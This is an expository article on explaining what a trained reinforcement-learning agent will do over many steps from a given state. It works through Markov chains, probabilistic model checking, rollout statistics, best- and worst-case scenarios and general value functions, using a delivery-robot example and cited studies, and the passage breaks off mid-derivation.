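# Explaining what a trained agent will tend to do over the long run from a given state

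## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Explaining an agent's long-run behaviour means telling someone what a trained system will tend to do over many steps from a given situation. The operator of a delivery robot might ask whether, in the next fifty steps from its present street corner, it will finish its round, break off to charge, or run out of battery on the way. Training is over, so the robot's behaviour no longer changes. But nobody wrote that behaviour as instructions, and the operator can't tell where the robot will be at step fifty by reading its control software.

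Most research on such questions concerns reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which an agent (a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Few people worked on explaining these agents before 2017, when the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies, 112 of which offered post-hoc explanation. Post-hoc methods explain a trained agent without changing it, so they are the only option for someone who receives a finished agent and does not want to retrain it.

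### The agent and its environment

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move from one state to the next, the probabilities of those moves, and the probabilities of starting in each state. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The delivery robot's state would include its position, its battery charge, the parcels on board and the traffic around it. If the robot takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a).

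The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. This assumption is easy to violate in practice. If the state description omits the battery's charge, two robots with different charges can be in the "same" state but have different futures, and any explanation based only on that description will be the same for both.

A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability π(a | s) of each action. Grand-Clément also allows policies that depend on the whole history of states and actions. A robot with a memory fits the simpler definition too, if the contents of its memory count as part of the state. Many trained policies are random on purpose. Grand-Clément notes that this is awkward in medicine, where a policy might choose among treatments, because part of the decision then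 depends on a random number generator, and it is not obvious how to explain that to a practitioner.

Training aims at reward over time, usually with a discount. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for each further step of delay, so that the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward fifty steps away keeps about 61% of its value when γ = 0.99, but only about 0.5% when γ = 0.9. The value function is the average discounted total reward over everything that might happen. V(s) is the average when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the average when it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

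V and Q predict only future reward. An operator who learns that V equals 37 at the street corner still doesn't know whether or when the robot will charge. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, raises the same problem with Q, which adds the agent's expectations about future rewards into a single number from which a reader cannot recover the individual expectations.

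### From a policy to a distribution over futures

Once the policy is fixed, no decisions remain. In state s the agent takes action a with probability π(a | s), and the environment then moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Adding up over the actions gives one number for each pair of states:

L(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

These numbers define a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. A very small one is enough to work with. Suppose a delivery robot is always either working, charging or stranded, and that each step takes it from the state on the left to one of the states along the top with these probabilities:

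| From | Working | Charging | Stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Charging | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Stranded | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A charging robot always returns to work, and a stranded robot stays stranded. The figures are invented and the model is crude. Unlike with a real battery, the risk per step is 2% whether the robot left the charger a moment ago or an hour ago.

A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions from the starting state onward, and the horizon is the number of steps that an explanation covers. A trajectory produced by running the policy, in a simulator or on the street, is called a rollout. Bekkemoen calculates the probability of a trajectory by multiplying the probability of the starting state by the probability of the action under the policy and the probability of the next state at every step. If the starting state is known, its probability is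 1. The robot chain's probabilities already sum over the actions, so the state sequence working, working, charging, working has probability 0.90 × 0.08 × 1.00 = 0.072.

A policy and its environment together determine a probability distribution over trajectories. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) defines this distribution for a fixed number of steps, and Grand-Clément uses a theorem of Ionescu-Tulcea to extend it to infinite trajectories.

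This distribution, taken from the starting state, completely answers the operator's question, but it is too large for the operator to use. Even the three-state robot, starting from working, has about 66 billion possible courses over fifty steps, none with a probability above 0.02. A person can therefore take in only a summary of the distribution. One summary is a single rollout, which is vivid but may be untypical. Another is an expected future outcome, meaning the average value, or the probability, of a chosen event exactly h steps ahead. This is easy to calculate for a small chain because, as Grand-Clément recalls, multiplying h copies of the table of probabilities together (its h-th power) gives the probability of being in each state at step h.

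Charging at exactly step fifty and charging at some point within fifty steps are different events with different probabilities, and an operator who asks about "the next fifty steps" probably means the latter. For stranding, the two probabilities are equal, but only because a stranded robot never recovers. The probabilities of more elaborate events can also be calculated. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) turns an MDP and a policy into a Markov chain in the same way, then works with the probability that a formula of temporal logic holds in it. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "the robot reaches the depot without ever blocking the emergency exit".

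Explaining what an agent will tend to do over the long run requires the transition probabilities, or a simulator or records that can stand in for them. These describe the environment as much as the agent, so a forecast made with last year's street map may be wrong if the streets have since changed. Bekkemoen observes that post-hoc methods place fewer requirements on the agent's internal workings than methods that modify the agent, but need more access to its environment.

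### What it will do, why it does it, and what it expected

What an agent will do, why it does it, and what it expected to happen are separate questions that people confuse. Bekkemoen's list of questions people ask about these agents separates description from justification. "What did, or will, the agent do?" calls for a description, and "Why did it do that?" calls for a justification. "Why did it not do this other thing?" calls for a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason the agent took one course rather than a named alternative. The list also includes questions about how the agent works in general, what it would do if something happened, and how to get it to act differently.

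A perfect forecast of the robot chain doesn't explain why the robot ends up in each state. One robot might set off for the charger on one working step in ten, reach it four times out of five, and otherwise run flat on the way. Its chances of working, charging or being stranded at the next step are then 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A second robot might always issue the same command, to continue its round, but come across a charging point on 8% of working steps and break down on 2%. Both robots have the same transition table, so forecasts of their states are identical at every horizon. But a charger closer to the route would help the first robot, which runs flat on charging trips, and might do nothing for the second, which breaks down on its round.

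The opposite error is just as easy to make. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a self-driving vehicle that navigates by road signs, each showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the vehicle turns right, so the sign explains the turn. But the road to the left leads to the destination by an equally long route, so the sign doesn't affect how far the vehicle travels. The vehicle ignores the distance printed on the sign, but an onlooker can use it to predict the length of the trip.

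Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. They criticise earlier work that, like theirs, used Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors) for confusing the three. Their categories do not exactly match what, why and expectation, because for each category they ask how much the features of a state contributed, which is always a kind of why question. But their distinction between an outcome and someone's estimate of it, including the agent's own, still applies here.

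That gap can be wide. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo lost one of its five games against the former world champion Lee Sedol. Towers reports that at move 79 of that game, AlphaGo's internal evaluation gave it a 70% chance of winning. By move 141 the figure was under 20%, and AlphaGo resigned. Towers counts the earlier figure as a delusion, but one defeat cannot establish that, because a player who correctly estimates its chances at 70% still loses three times in ten. Nor could anyone watching at move 79 have known whether the estimate was sound. That requires comparing many such estimates with what actually followed. Some agents have no such estimates to check, because they consist only of a policy and compute no estimate of the future when they act.

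An explanation of why an agent acts can be plausible without being valid. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) caution against such rationalisations when discussing systems that learn from human examples to put an agent's actions into words. These rationalisations may increase trust in the agent, but that trust isn't based on how the agent decides.

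### One action, one starting state, or the whole policy

In the standard terms, a local explanation accounts for one choice of action and a global explanation describes the whole policy. The operator's question fits neither, because it concerns a single starting state and the fifty actions that follow from it. Bekkemoen handles such cases by splitting the local category into explanations that use only an action's immediate context and explanations that cover its short-term and long-term consequences. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers, finds no agreed way of classifying them, and proposes sorting them by whether they explain the policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a particular action. A long-run question fits best under sequences, although the sequence to be explained has not happened yet.

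A summary of the whole policy is too coarse for the operator because it covers many starting states at once. It might correctly show that robots of this model nearly always complete their rounds, but the robot at the corner may have a tenth of its charge left and a hill in front of it. Likewise, a good forecast from that corner supports no conclusion about the fleet. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a September 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Baier, Keane and colleagues found that many existing approaches explained single actions in isolation, while others summarised entire policies at a level often too high to help.

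The same five organisers, Baier, Keane and colleagues, developed the point in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They define sequential decision-making as a series of related decisions over time, made in pursuit of a goal or a total reward, where each decision may depend on earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states. Explainable AI developed around classifiers, which take one input and give one output, and its best-known tools fit that case. The main one, feature attribution, scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For images, the result is often a saliency map, which highlights the regions that mattered most. Applied to the robot, it might highlight a pedestrian crossing as the reason for braking. Baier and colleagues grant that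 this can reveal what influenced the choice of an action, but they object that it does not show how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

The formula for the probability of a trajectory shows how much an explanation of a single action leaves out. Over fifty steps from a known starting state, that probability is a product of a hundred factors, fifty from the policy and fifty from the environment. Highlighting the inputs behind the first action helps explain one of these factors. It doesn't explain the other forty-nine choices, most of which the agent will make in states it has not yet reached, or anything the environment contributes.

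Even a complete view of the policy would not be enough to show what the agent will do over the long run. Bekkemoen describes a policy for a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must get up a hill. The policy is one short equation that sets the acceleration to 0.62 divided by the logarithm of one of the state variables. Anyone can read it and work out the next action, but to find out whether the car reaches the top, one has to apply the equation repeatedly, together with the physics of the hill.

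Attribution is still useful. If a developer learns from it that the robot brakes because of a shop sign rather than the crossing, they have found a fault and have reason to worry about every street with a similar sign. Beechey and colleagues apply attribution to long-run outcomes as well as single actions, by explaining expected return, the expected discounted total of future reward. But this gives each feature's share of one number rather than a sequence of events. Milani and colleagues are more critical of saliency maps in particular, calling them insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective.

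The 2026 overview distinguishes three things to explain about an agent: its sequence of decisions, the algorithm that produces them, and the environment in which it acts. The operator asks about the decisions, but an answer must also cover the environment, and needs to say very little about the algorithm. Several of the open problems that Baier and colleagues list bear directly on long horizons. A policy can be too complex to communicate even when it is fully known. Events occur that the system's model never included. An agent may change its plan after someone has explained the old one, and it is unclear how to explain the change, or when to offer an explanation. The overview is a short survey that makes an argument and contains no experiments, so it is better evidence of what researchers consider unsolved than of what works.

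### Who is asking

Anyone with a use for an explanation is a stakeholder. Bekkemoen notes that researchers group stakeholders by either role or expertise, and people in the same role can differ in expertise. For example, an operator with an engineering degree may be happy with a table of transition probabilities that would mean nothing to another operator on the same shift.

Developers want to find and fix faults, so rare bad futures matter more to them than common ones. They need to know at which state a bad trajectory diverged from the good ones. They can also use V and Q, and they usually have the simulator.

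An operator responsible for a robot in a given state has limited time to step in. It helps to know that the robot has a one in two chance of being stranded within fifty steps, but the operator also needs to know when that is likely to happen, because there may be time to send a van before step forty-five but not before step five. Explanations of single actions tend to come too late to be useful, since the action is already under way.

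Domain experts know the work but often know nothing about machine learning. A dispatcher who has planned delivery rounds for years can judge whether the robot's course is sensible if the explanation describes it in terms of streets, parcels and charging stops. Experts often have another course in mind and ask why the robot did not take it. Sometimes they also learn from the explanation, and Bekkemoen lists new insight into the problem itself as one reason for wanting explanations.

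An auditor wants proof that the robots stay within a limit. If a city permits them on condition that fewer than one in a thousand blocks a pavement in a day, a few well-chosen rollouts can't show that they meet it. The auditor needs a probability, the range of starting states for which it holds, the environment used to measure it, and enough detail to repeat the measurement.

People the robot affects, such as a wheelchair user on the same pavement, did not choose the starting state and cannot inspect the agent. They need to know what the robot will do when it meets them, whether it treats them worse than others, and whom to hold responsible if it does. An explanation in terms of the agent's expected reward provides none of this information, because the reward may not account for their inconvenience.

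## Running the agent forward and choosing which futures to show

The delivery robot's transition table is enough to calculate its chance of being stranded within fifty steps. If the robot is working now, the first row of the table gives its chances of working, charging or being stranded after one step as 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. After two steps, the chance of working is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 1.00 = 0.89, because a working robot has either stayed at work or come back from the charger. The chance of charging is 0.072 and the chance of being stranded is 0.038. Repeating the calculation gives a 31% chance of being stranded by step twenty and 61% by step fifty. At step fifty, the robot has a 36% chance of working and a 3% chance of charging.

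### Exact answers from a known chain

Repeating this arithmetic for fifty rounds is the same as raising the table to the fiftieth power, which shows only where the robot is likely to be at step fifty. Finding the chance that something happens at any point by then requires changing the table first. For charging, the change is to make the robot stay at the charger permanently once it arrives. The fiftieth power of the changed table then gives an 80% chance that the robot has charged at least once, compared with a 3% chance that it is charging at exactly step fifty.

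With no horizon, the calculation becomes an equation. Let x be the chance that a working robot ever charges. On its next step it charges with probability 0.08, carries on working with probability 0.90 and faces the same chance x again, or is stranded and never charges. So x = 0.08 + 0.90x, which gives x = 0.8. Let y be the chance that a working robot is ever stranded. A charging robot always goes back to work, so y = 0.02 + 0.90y + 0.08y, which gives y = 1. Every robot is eventually stranded, but this result is almost useless because it holds for any agent that runs forever with some minimum risk at every stage. A question about failure therefore needs a horizon. The average time until a robot is stranded is more informative. A similar equation gives 54 steps, although half the robots are stranded by step 38, because a few last a very long time and raise the average.

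### Checking a trained policy

Real chains have thousands or millions of states, and people ask about more complicated events than stranding. Probabilistic model checking automates the calculation. Someone describes the environment in a formal language and writes the event as a temporal logic formula, and a program computes the event's probability. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) explains that a simulation estimates this probability from sampled paths, whereas a model checker computes it on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error.

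*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) made the method practical for neural networks with a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, an existing model checker. The tool passes the starting state to the policy, which returns an action. It looks up the states that action can lead to, adds them to the chain with their probabilities, and repeats the process for each new state until none are left. This works regardless of the network's internal structure, but it requires a formal model of the environment. The tool does not check that this model matches the environment in which the agent trained.

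One of their tests used Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to fetch a Frisbee without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other. Under the policy they trained, the agent fell into a hole with probability 0.18. They also computed the chance of success from each cell, which is what someone asking about a particular starting state needs. For example, the chance was 0.76 from one cell the agent might slip into.

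Gross (2026) later applied the method to a more practical problem in *COOL-MC*, a case study that shares the tool's name. Gross checked a trained policy that decides how many units of platelets to order each day for a blood bank, which must use them within about five days of donation. The model divides each day into an ordering step and a demand step, and the policy has a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps, or 100 days. The full model has 1,684,220 states, but the policy's behaviour rules out most of them, and the chain for this question had only 5,209. The risk depended strongly on the horizon, rising by an average of about 11% of its value for each 25 steps added between 150 and 400.

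A model checker can also compute how likely a bad future is to come about in a particular way. In the platelet study, the probability that stock stays at five units or more at every step until it suddenly runs out was 1.5%. This is a lower limit on the probability of a stockout without warning, because the formula excludes any stockout after an earlier dip below five, even if the dip came in the first week and stock recovered before running out overnight two months later. Gross's conclusion that about half of all stockouts follow a decline through low stock, which would give a manager time to react, is therefore too generous.

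Gross (2026), in a third paper with the main title *COOL-MC*, examined a policy for maintaining three bridges on a shared budget. The probability that at least one bridge fails within twenty years is 3.55%, which took 51 seconds to compute on a chain of 27,856 states. The probability that at least one bridge becomes "poor" on the inspection scale is 36%. Computing this took only 5,174 states, because there is no need to follow a path after its outcome is known. Gross warns that the model's deterioration rates are artificial, so these probabilities are exact for the model but don't describe a real bridge network.

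The bridge study also shows how a forecast can miss failures that occur after its horizon. The policy receives the current year as an input, and Gross altered this input so that the policy always acted as though it were in years 16 to 19 of the twenty. The failure probability rose to 7.5%. The policy apparently maintains the bridge less well near the end of the twenty years, and neglect in year 19 may well cause a collapse in year 22, which a twenty-year forecast leaves out.

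*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) evaluates a trained policy in a benchmark model of intensive care built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieves a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest that any policy can reach in this model. This figure is an average over arriving patients, because the calculation starts from an artificial state that leads to each patient condition as often as it occurs among admissions. A doctor would want the figure for the patient in front of them, which requires starting the calculation from that patient's state. That figure could be far from 0.8751 in either direction.

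According to the same study, the tool's main restrictions are that it needs a finite set of actions and a policy without memory. An agent's memory can be written into the state, but this makes the chain larger. The policy can choose actions at random. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) handles such policies by summing over the actions, as for the robot. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies model checking to language models that choose actions from the current state alone.

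Model size is the hardest limit. Gross and colleagues tested an agent that had to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, the full model was too large for Storm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Fixing the policy removed three quarters of the transitions but only about 7% of the states, far less than in the platelet study. The check then succeeded after about 55 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the chain. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain had almost three million states and the check failed.

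An exact check, where possible, can catch errors that comparing single actions would miss. In Gross's experiments, large language models wrote the weights of small policy networks directly, and model checking then tested whether the networks met a requirement. In one run, a round of corrections raised the network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4%, but the corrected network broke a safety requirement about keeping fuel in reserve. A policy can choose correctly in nearly every state and still fail over the long run if its few mistakes are in states that matter.

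### Estimating from repeated rollouts

Most agents act in environments too large or too poorly understood to write down as a chain. What remains is to run the agent many times from the same starting state and count. If the event occurs in k of n independent rollouts, k/n estimates its probability p, and the typical error of this estimate, its standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The probability of stranding by step fifty is p = 0.61, and a hundred rollouts estimate it with a standard error of about five percentage points. About 95% of such estimates will fall within two standard errors of the true value, between about 51% and 71%. Ten thousand rollouts reduce the standard error to half a point. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many rollouts.

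The formula contains neither the number of states nor the horizon, so a chain with a billion states needs no more rollouts than the robot's three-state chain if the event is equally likely in both, although each rollout takes longer to run. This is the main advantage of sampling over exact calculation. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe while they learn, compares the two methods. An exact check of a property over H steps takes a number of matrix multiplications proportional to H, while the number of paths to sample depends only on the desired error and confidence. The paper's formula requires about 18,400 paths for an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence. By the standard error, 9,600 would be enough even in the worst case, p = 0.5, but that is an approximation, whereas the larger number is guaranteed to be enough for every p.

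Sampling handles rare events poorly. If an event never occurs in n rollouts, its estimated probability and the estimated standard error are both zero, even though the event may still occur. A better approach is to find the largest true probability p that is still plausible after n rollouts without the event. The chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 rollouts without a stranding, a true rate of up to about 1% remains plausible at 95% confidence.

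Under the rule, the city auditor who wants to know that fewer than one robot in a thousand blocks a pavement in a day needs about 3,000 simulated robot-days without a blockage. If one blockage occurs, the number rises to about 4,700. These figures assume that the runs are independent, that they begin in the states the permit covers, and that the simulator is correct. More rollouts do not reduce the simulator's errors.

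In the platelet study, the number of rollouts needed varies widely with the size of the risk. Estimating a stockout risk of 2.9% with a standard error one tenth that size takes about 3,300 rollouts, a modest amount of computation. Gross also computed the lowest risk that any ordering policy could achieve in the model, about 3 in ten billion. Confirming by rollouts that a policy's risk is no higher than that would take nearly ten billion of them, all free of stockouts.

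### A likely future, a good one and a bad one

Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, propose answering the question "What is likely to happen from this state?" with three scenarios, which show what the future would look like in a way that a percentage does not. Each scenario is a sequence of states and actions of fixed length k. One is the most probable sequence, and the other two are the best and the worst for the agent, judged by default on the reward at the last step.

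The worst imaginable sequence may be too far-fetched to be worth showing, so Saulières and colleagues consider only credible scenarios. Each action must be at least β times as probable as the policy's most likely action in that state, and each transition must be at least α times as probable as the environment's most likely response to that action. Both thresholds range from 0, which excludes nothing, to 1, which allows only the most likely action or transition. Because the thresholds are relative, there is always at least one way to continue.

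They can also exclude important outcomes. Of the two robots with identical transition tables, one runs flat on charging trips and the other breaks down on its round. Suppose both thresholds are 0.1. The first robot sets off for the charger with probability 0.1, which is 0.11 times the probability of carrying on, and it is a quarter as likely to run flat as to arrive. Both ratios pass, so its worst credible scenario ends with a flat battery. The second robot is only 0.022 times as likely to break down as to have an uneventful step, and 0.089 times as likely to meet a charging point. Both ratios fail, so its only credible future is fifty steps of uninterrupted work. Yet both robots have a 61% chance of being stranded by step fifty, because a small risk can fail the threshold at every step and still add up to the most likely outcome.

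Finding the true best and worst scenarios can take a lot of computation, so Saulières and colleagues approximate them by treating the environment as a second agent. Using reinforcement learning, a hostile environment learns to choose the transitions that hurt the agent most, and a favourable one learns to choose those that help it most. Each takes the current state and the agent's latest action as input and picks what happens next from the physically possible outcomes, such as the direction in which the agent slides on Frozen Lake. After training, producing a scenario takes k steps of play between the agent and the learned environment. The third scenario needs no learning, because it follows the agent's action and the most likely transition at every step. The approximate versions apply only to agents that always take the same action in the same state.

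This shortcut has a side effect that the paper does not discuss. In the approximate scenarios, the threshold α applies to the learned environment's choices rather than to the original probabilities. A hostile environment may therefore string together transitions that are each very unlikely, and the result does not show how improbable the whole sequence is.

Saulières and colleagues found no measure of quality for such scenarios, so they devised three scores, each based on 10,000 random rollouts from the same state. The score for a favourable scenario is the share of rollouts that turn out no better than it, and the score for a hostile scenario is the share that turn out no worse, so 1 is perfect for both. The score for the likely scenario is the difference between its quality and the average quality of the rollouts, on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0 is perfect.

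On Frozen Lake they used k = 5. Few five-step paths reach the Frisbee, so reward alone could not separate good scenarios from bad ones. They therefore added the agent's learned estimate of future reward to the measure of quality. On a 4 × 4 map, the hostile and favourable scenarios scored a perfect 1 from all seven starting cells they tried. From one cell, the hostile environment pushed the agent into a hole, and the favourable one took it to the Frisbee by the shortest route. On an 8 × 8 map, with twenty starting cells chosen at random, the averages were 0.83 for hostile scenarios and 0.82 for favourable ones. Most individual scores were still perfect, and the low ones came from a part of the map that the agent had rarely visited in training.

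In the other test, with k = 6, four drones tried to cover as much of a windy grid as possible without hitting trees or each other. The trained policy was nearly optimal. Over thirty random starting positions, the hostile scenarios averaged 0.94 and the favourable ones 0.92. In one example, the hostile wind made two drones crash, while the favourable wind brought all four into perfect position within five steps.

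A score of 1 means that none of 10,000 rollouts beat the scenario. By the rule of three, the chance that a random rollout would beat it is at most about 0.03%. For five steps on ice, a score of 1 is close to proof that nothing beats the scenario, because each sequence of five slides has a probability of 1 in 243, and 10,000 rollouts will almost certainly include them all. Over fifty steps it would prove very little, because the worst sequence could be so improbable that 10,000 rollouts would almost certainly miss it. Saulières and colleagues kept k small so that people could take in the scenarios, and they point out that a larger k adds hardly any computing time. For longer scenarios, they suggest showing only the first and last steps, with a summary of the middle. They report no test of longer scenarios or of whether people understand the short ones.

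The method may be more useful to developers than to operators. On a 7 × 7 map that a careful agent could cross without risk, the hostile environment learned nothing because the agent never gave it an opportunity to do harm. Saulières and colleagues take this as strong evidence of a good policy, which is reasonable on a small grid. In a larger environment, a hostile learner might also find nothing because it trained too briefly or never came across the dangerous states. Saulières and colleagues also accept that the scenarios can't be expected to be better than the policy they explain.

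### When finding a scenario is hard

The case for learned environments rests on a proof that finding the true best or worst scenario of length k is W[1]-hard. The term comes from the study of problems in which one number, here k, is small but the rest of the input may be large. Such a problem counts as tractable if some method solves it with a running time that is any function of k, however steep, times a fixed power of the input's size. Computer scientists believe that no such method exists for W[1]-hard problems, so the power itself will tend to rise as k increases.

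The proof shows that finding the worst scenario is at least as hard as finding cliques, a well-known hard problem. In a network of points joined by lines, a clique is a group of points in which every point has a line to every other. Suppose an agent does nothing while the environment moves it at random along the lines, and the state records its position and every point it has visited. After k moves to new points, it has visited k + 1 points, and the reward is the number of lines missing between them. The worst possible reward, zero, is achievable exactly when the starting point belongs to a clique of k + 1 points. Anyone who could find the worst scenario quickly could therefore find cliques quickly. A variation on the argument covers the most probable scenario, provided α is below 1.

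This proof depends on the state recording both the current position and the set of points already visited. A network of thirty points has a short description, but thirty positions combined with every possible set of visited points make about 16 billion states. The problem is hard relative to the length of that description. It would be easy if the input were instead a complete list of states and transitions, because dynamic programming could then work backwards from the end. It would find the worst reward reachable from each state in one step, use those answers to find the worst reachable in two steps, and so on up to k, taking time proportional to k times the number of transitions. The same method finds the most probable path by multiplying probabilities along the way. The credibility thresholds don't make the problem harder, since they only remove some of the transitions.

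So the hardness result is no obstacle for an agent whose chain fits in a computer's memory. Frozen Lake has only 16 or 64 cells, so an exact search would have found its best and worst scenarios immediately. The platelet chain has about five thousand states and is just as manageable. Learned environments become worthwhile when nobody can list the states, as may happen with several drones on a large map, but the quality of the scenarios is also hardest to check in those cases.

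### How a likely path can mislead

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot asks for the single most probable future. We can compute it exactly, and the table shows it alongside the probabilities of the events the operator cares about.

| Steps ahead | Charges at least once | Stranded by then | Most probable path | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 17% | works throughout | 35% |
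| 20 | 70% | 31% | works throughout | 12% |
| 50 | 80% | 61% | stranded at the first step | 2% |
| 100 | 80% | 85% | stranded at the first step | 2% |

In the most probable path over twenty steps, the robot works the whole time without charging or being stranded, although it has a 70% chance of charging and a 31% chance of being stranded. That path has only a 12% chance of happening. The other 88% is divided among many paths that differ in when the robot charges or is stranded, and each of them is less likely than uninterrupted work.

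The most likely path changes when the horizon grows from 37 steps to 38. Each further step of work multiplies a path's probability by 0.9, so the probability of working throughout falls below 2% at step 38. A path that begins with stranding stays at 2% however long the horizon, because a stranded robot stays stranded with probability 1. An operator who asked about 37 steps would therefore see the robot work without a break, while one who asked about 38 would see the same robot fail at once. The robot will probably be stranded by step 50, as in the longer path, but that path puts the stranding far too early, since the average wait is 54 steps.

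Choosing the most likely move at each step, as the approximate likely scenario does, gives a different path again. The most likely state after work is always work, so this path never includes stranding, even at a hundred steps, when 85% of robots are stranded. The drones had the same problem on a smaller scale. The wind was most likely to push them to the right, with probability 0.4, so in the likely scenario it blew to the right every time. Six such gusts in a row have a probability of 0.4%. The scenario still scored well because the score compares only the quality of the final position with the average, and drones blown steadily to the right can end up in a position of ordinary quality.

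Random rollouts don't have this bias, since each outcome appears as often as it occurs, but a handful of them is a noisy sample. Three random fifty-step rollouts of the robot will all end the same way 28% of the time, either all stranded or none. Ten rollouts will include no example of a rarer event, such as the platelet stockout, three times out of four. Anyone who shows a few rollouts should therefore take the frequencies from a much larger set. The operator could watch one rollout that ends in stranding and one that doesn't, with the first labelled "61 in 100 robots are stranded by step fifty, about half of them in the first twenty steps."

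## Predicting which events will happen, and when

Rollouts give the operator a probability for only one starting state, so someone has to run the simulator again when the robot reaches the next street corner. A value function needs no new simulation, but many different futures share the same value. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the value of the robot's current state is 10. The robot may be one step from a delivery worth 10, or certain to make a delivery worth 20 at step 70, since 0.99⁶⁹ is almost a half. It may have an even chance of earning 20 on the next step and nothing afterwards. Or it may be about to earn 15 for a delivery and lose 5 for blocking a pavement.

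Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, address this problem by modifying the agent's own reward estimator. Another option is to leave the agent unchanged and train a separate predictor, which can also cover events that carry no reward, such as a blocked pavement that the reward function does not penalise.

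### Predicting any chosen quantity

The methods that learn a value function work equally well if the quantity they add up is something other than reward. Let step 1 be the agent's move from the starting state s to the next state, and let c₁ be the chosen quantity on that move, c₂ the same quantity on the following move, and so on. A general value function is the average of

c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …

over everything that might happen when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If c is the reward, this is the familiar Q. If c is 1 whenever the robot arrives at a charger and 0 otherwise, it is the discounted number of charging stops.

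*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) introduced general value functions as a way for robots to store knowledge about the world. Its system runs many small learners in parallel, each answering one question. Each learner has its own policy, quantity to add up, rule for when to stop adding, and final value to add on stopping. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) defines each question by a sensor reading, a policy and a time scale, and notes that these can easily be combined into millions of questions.

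A general value function identifies the quantity being predicted, but not when the events will occur. For the three-state delivery robot, starting in the working state with γ = 0.99, the discounted number of charging stops is 2.6. That figure combines stops in the next few minutes with stops hundreds of steps away. Even without the discount, the operator would learn only that a robot charges four times on average before it is stranded.

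The expected future outcome, Eₕ(s, a), is the average of cₕ alone, so each step has its own prediction. E₁ describes the immediate result of action a, and E₅₀ describes what happens on the fiftieth move. The general value function is the discounted sum of these terms, E₁ + γE₂ + γ²E₃ + …, and the separate terms cannot be recovered from that total.

### Learning each horizon from the one before

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri et al., 2025) uses these separate terms as an explanation. Someone chooses a horizon H and the outcomes of interest, which can be rewards or events. For a given state and first action, the method predicts each outcome at every step from 1 to H.

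It gets there indirectly, by learning a running total for each horizon. The fixed-horizon value Fₕ(s, a) is the discounted total over the first h steps:

Fₕ = E₁ + γE₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹Eₕ

with F₀ = 0. The total for h steps equals the outcome of the first step plus the discounted total for the h − 1 steps that follow it. So Fₕ(s, a) is the average of c₁ + γFₕ₋₁(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. Subtracting successive totals recovers the outcome of a single step:

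Eₕ = (Fₕ − Fₕ₋₁) / γʰ⁻¹

If γ = 1, this is plain subtraction. For the robot's charging stops, starting from working, the first four steps are:

| Horizon h | Expected stops in the first h steps, Fₕ | Chance of a stop at step h, Eₕ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0800 | 0.0800 |
| 2 | 0.1520 | 0.0720 |
| 3 | 0.2232 | 0.0712 |
| 4 | 0.2930 | 0.0698 |

Temporal difference learning, a standard technique, estimates these totals from recorded moves, without the transition table. Suppose the current estimate of F₃ for a working robot is 0.20, and a record shows a working robot arriving at a charger. The arrival counts as one stop, and a charging robot makes another 0.08 stops on average in the two remaining steps, so the target for this record is 1.08. The learner moves its estimate part of the way towards the target. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.288. Most other records show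 the robot continuing to work, which gives a target of 0.152 and brings the estimate back down. The average target, weighted by how often each kind of record occurs, is 0.2232, which is the correct value of F₃.

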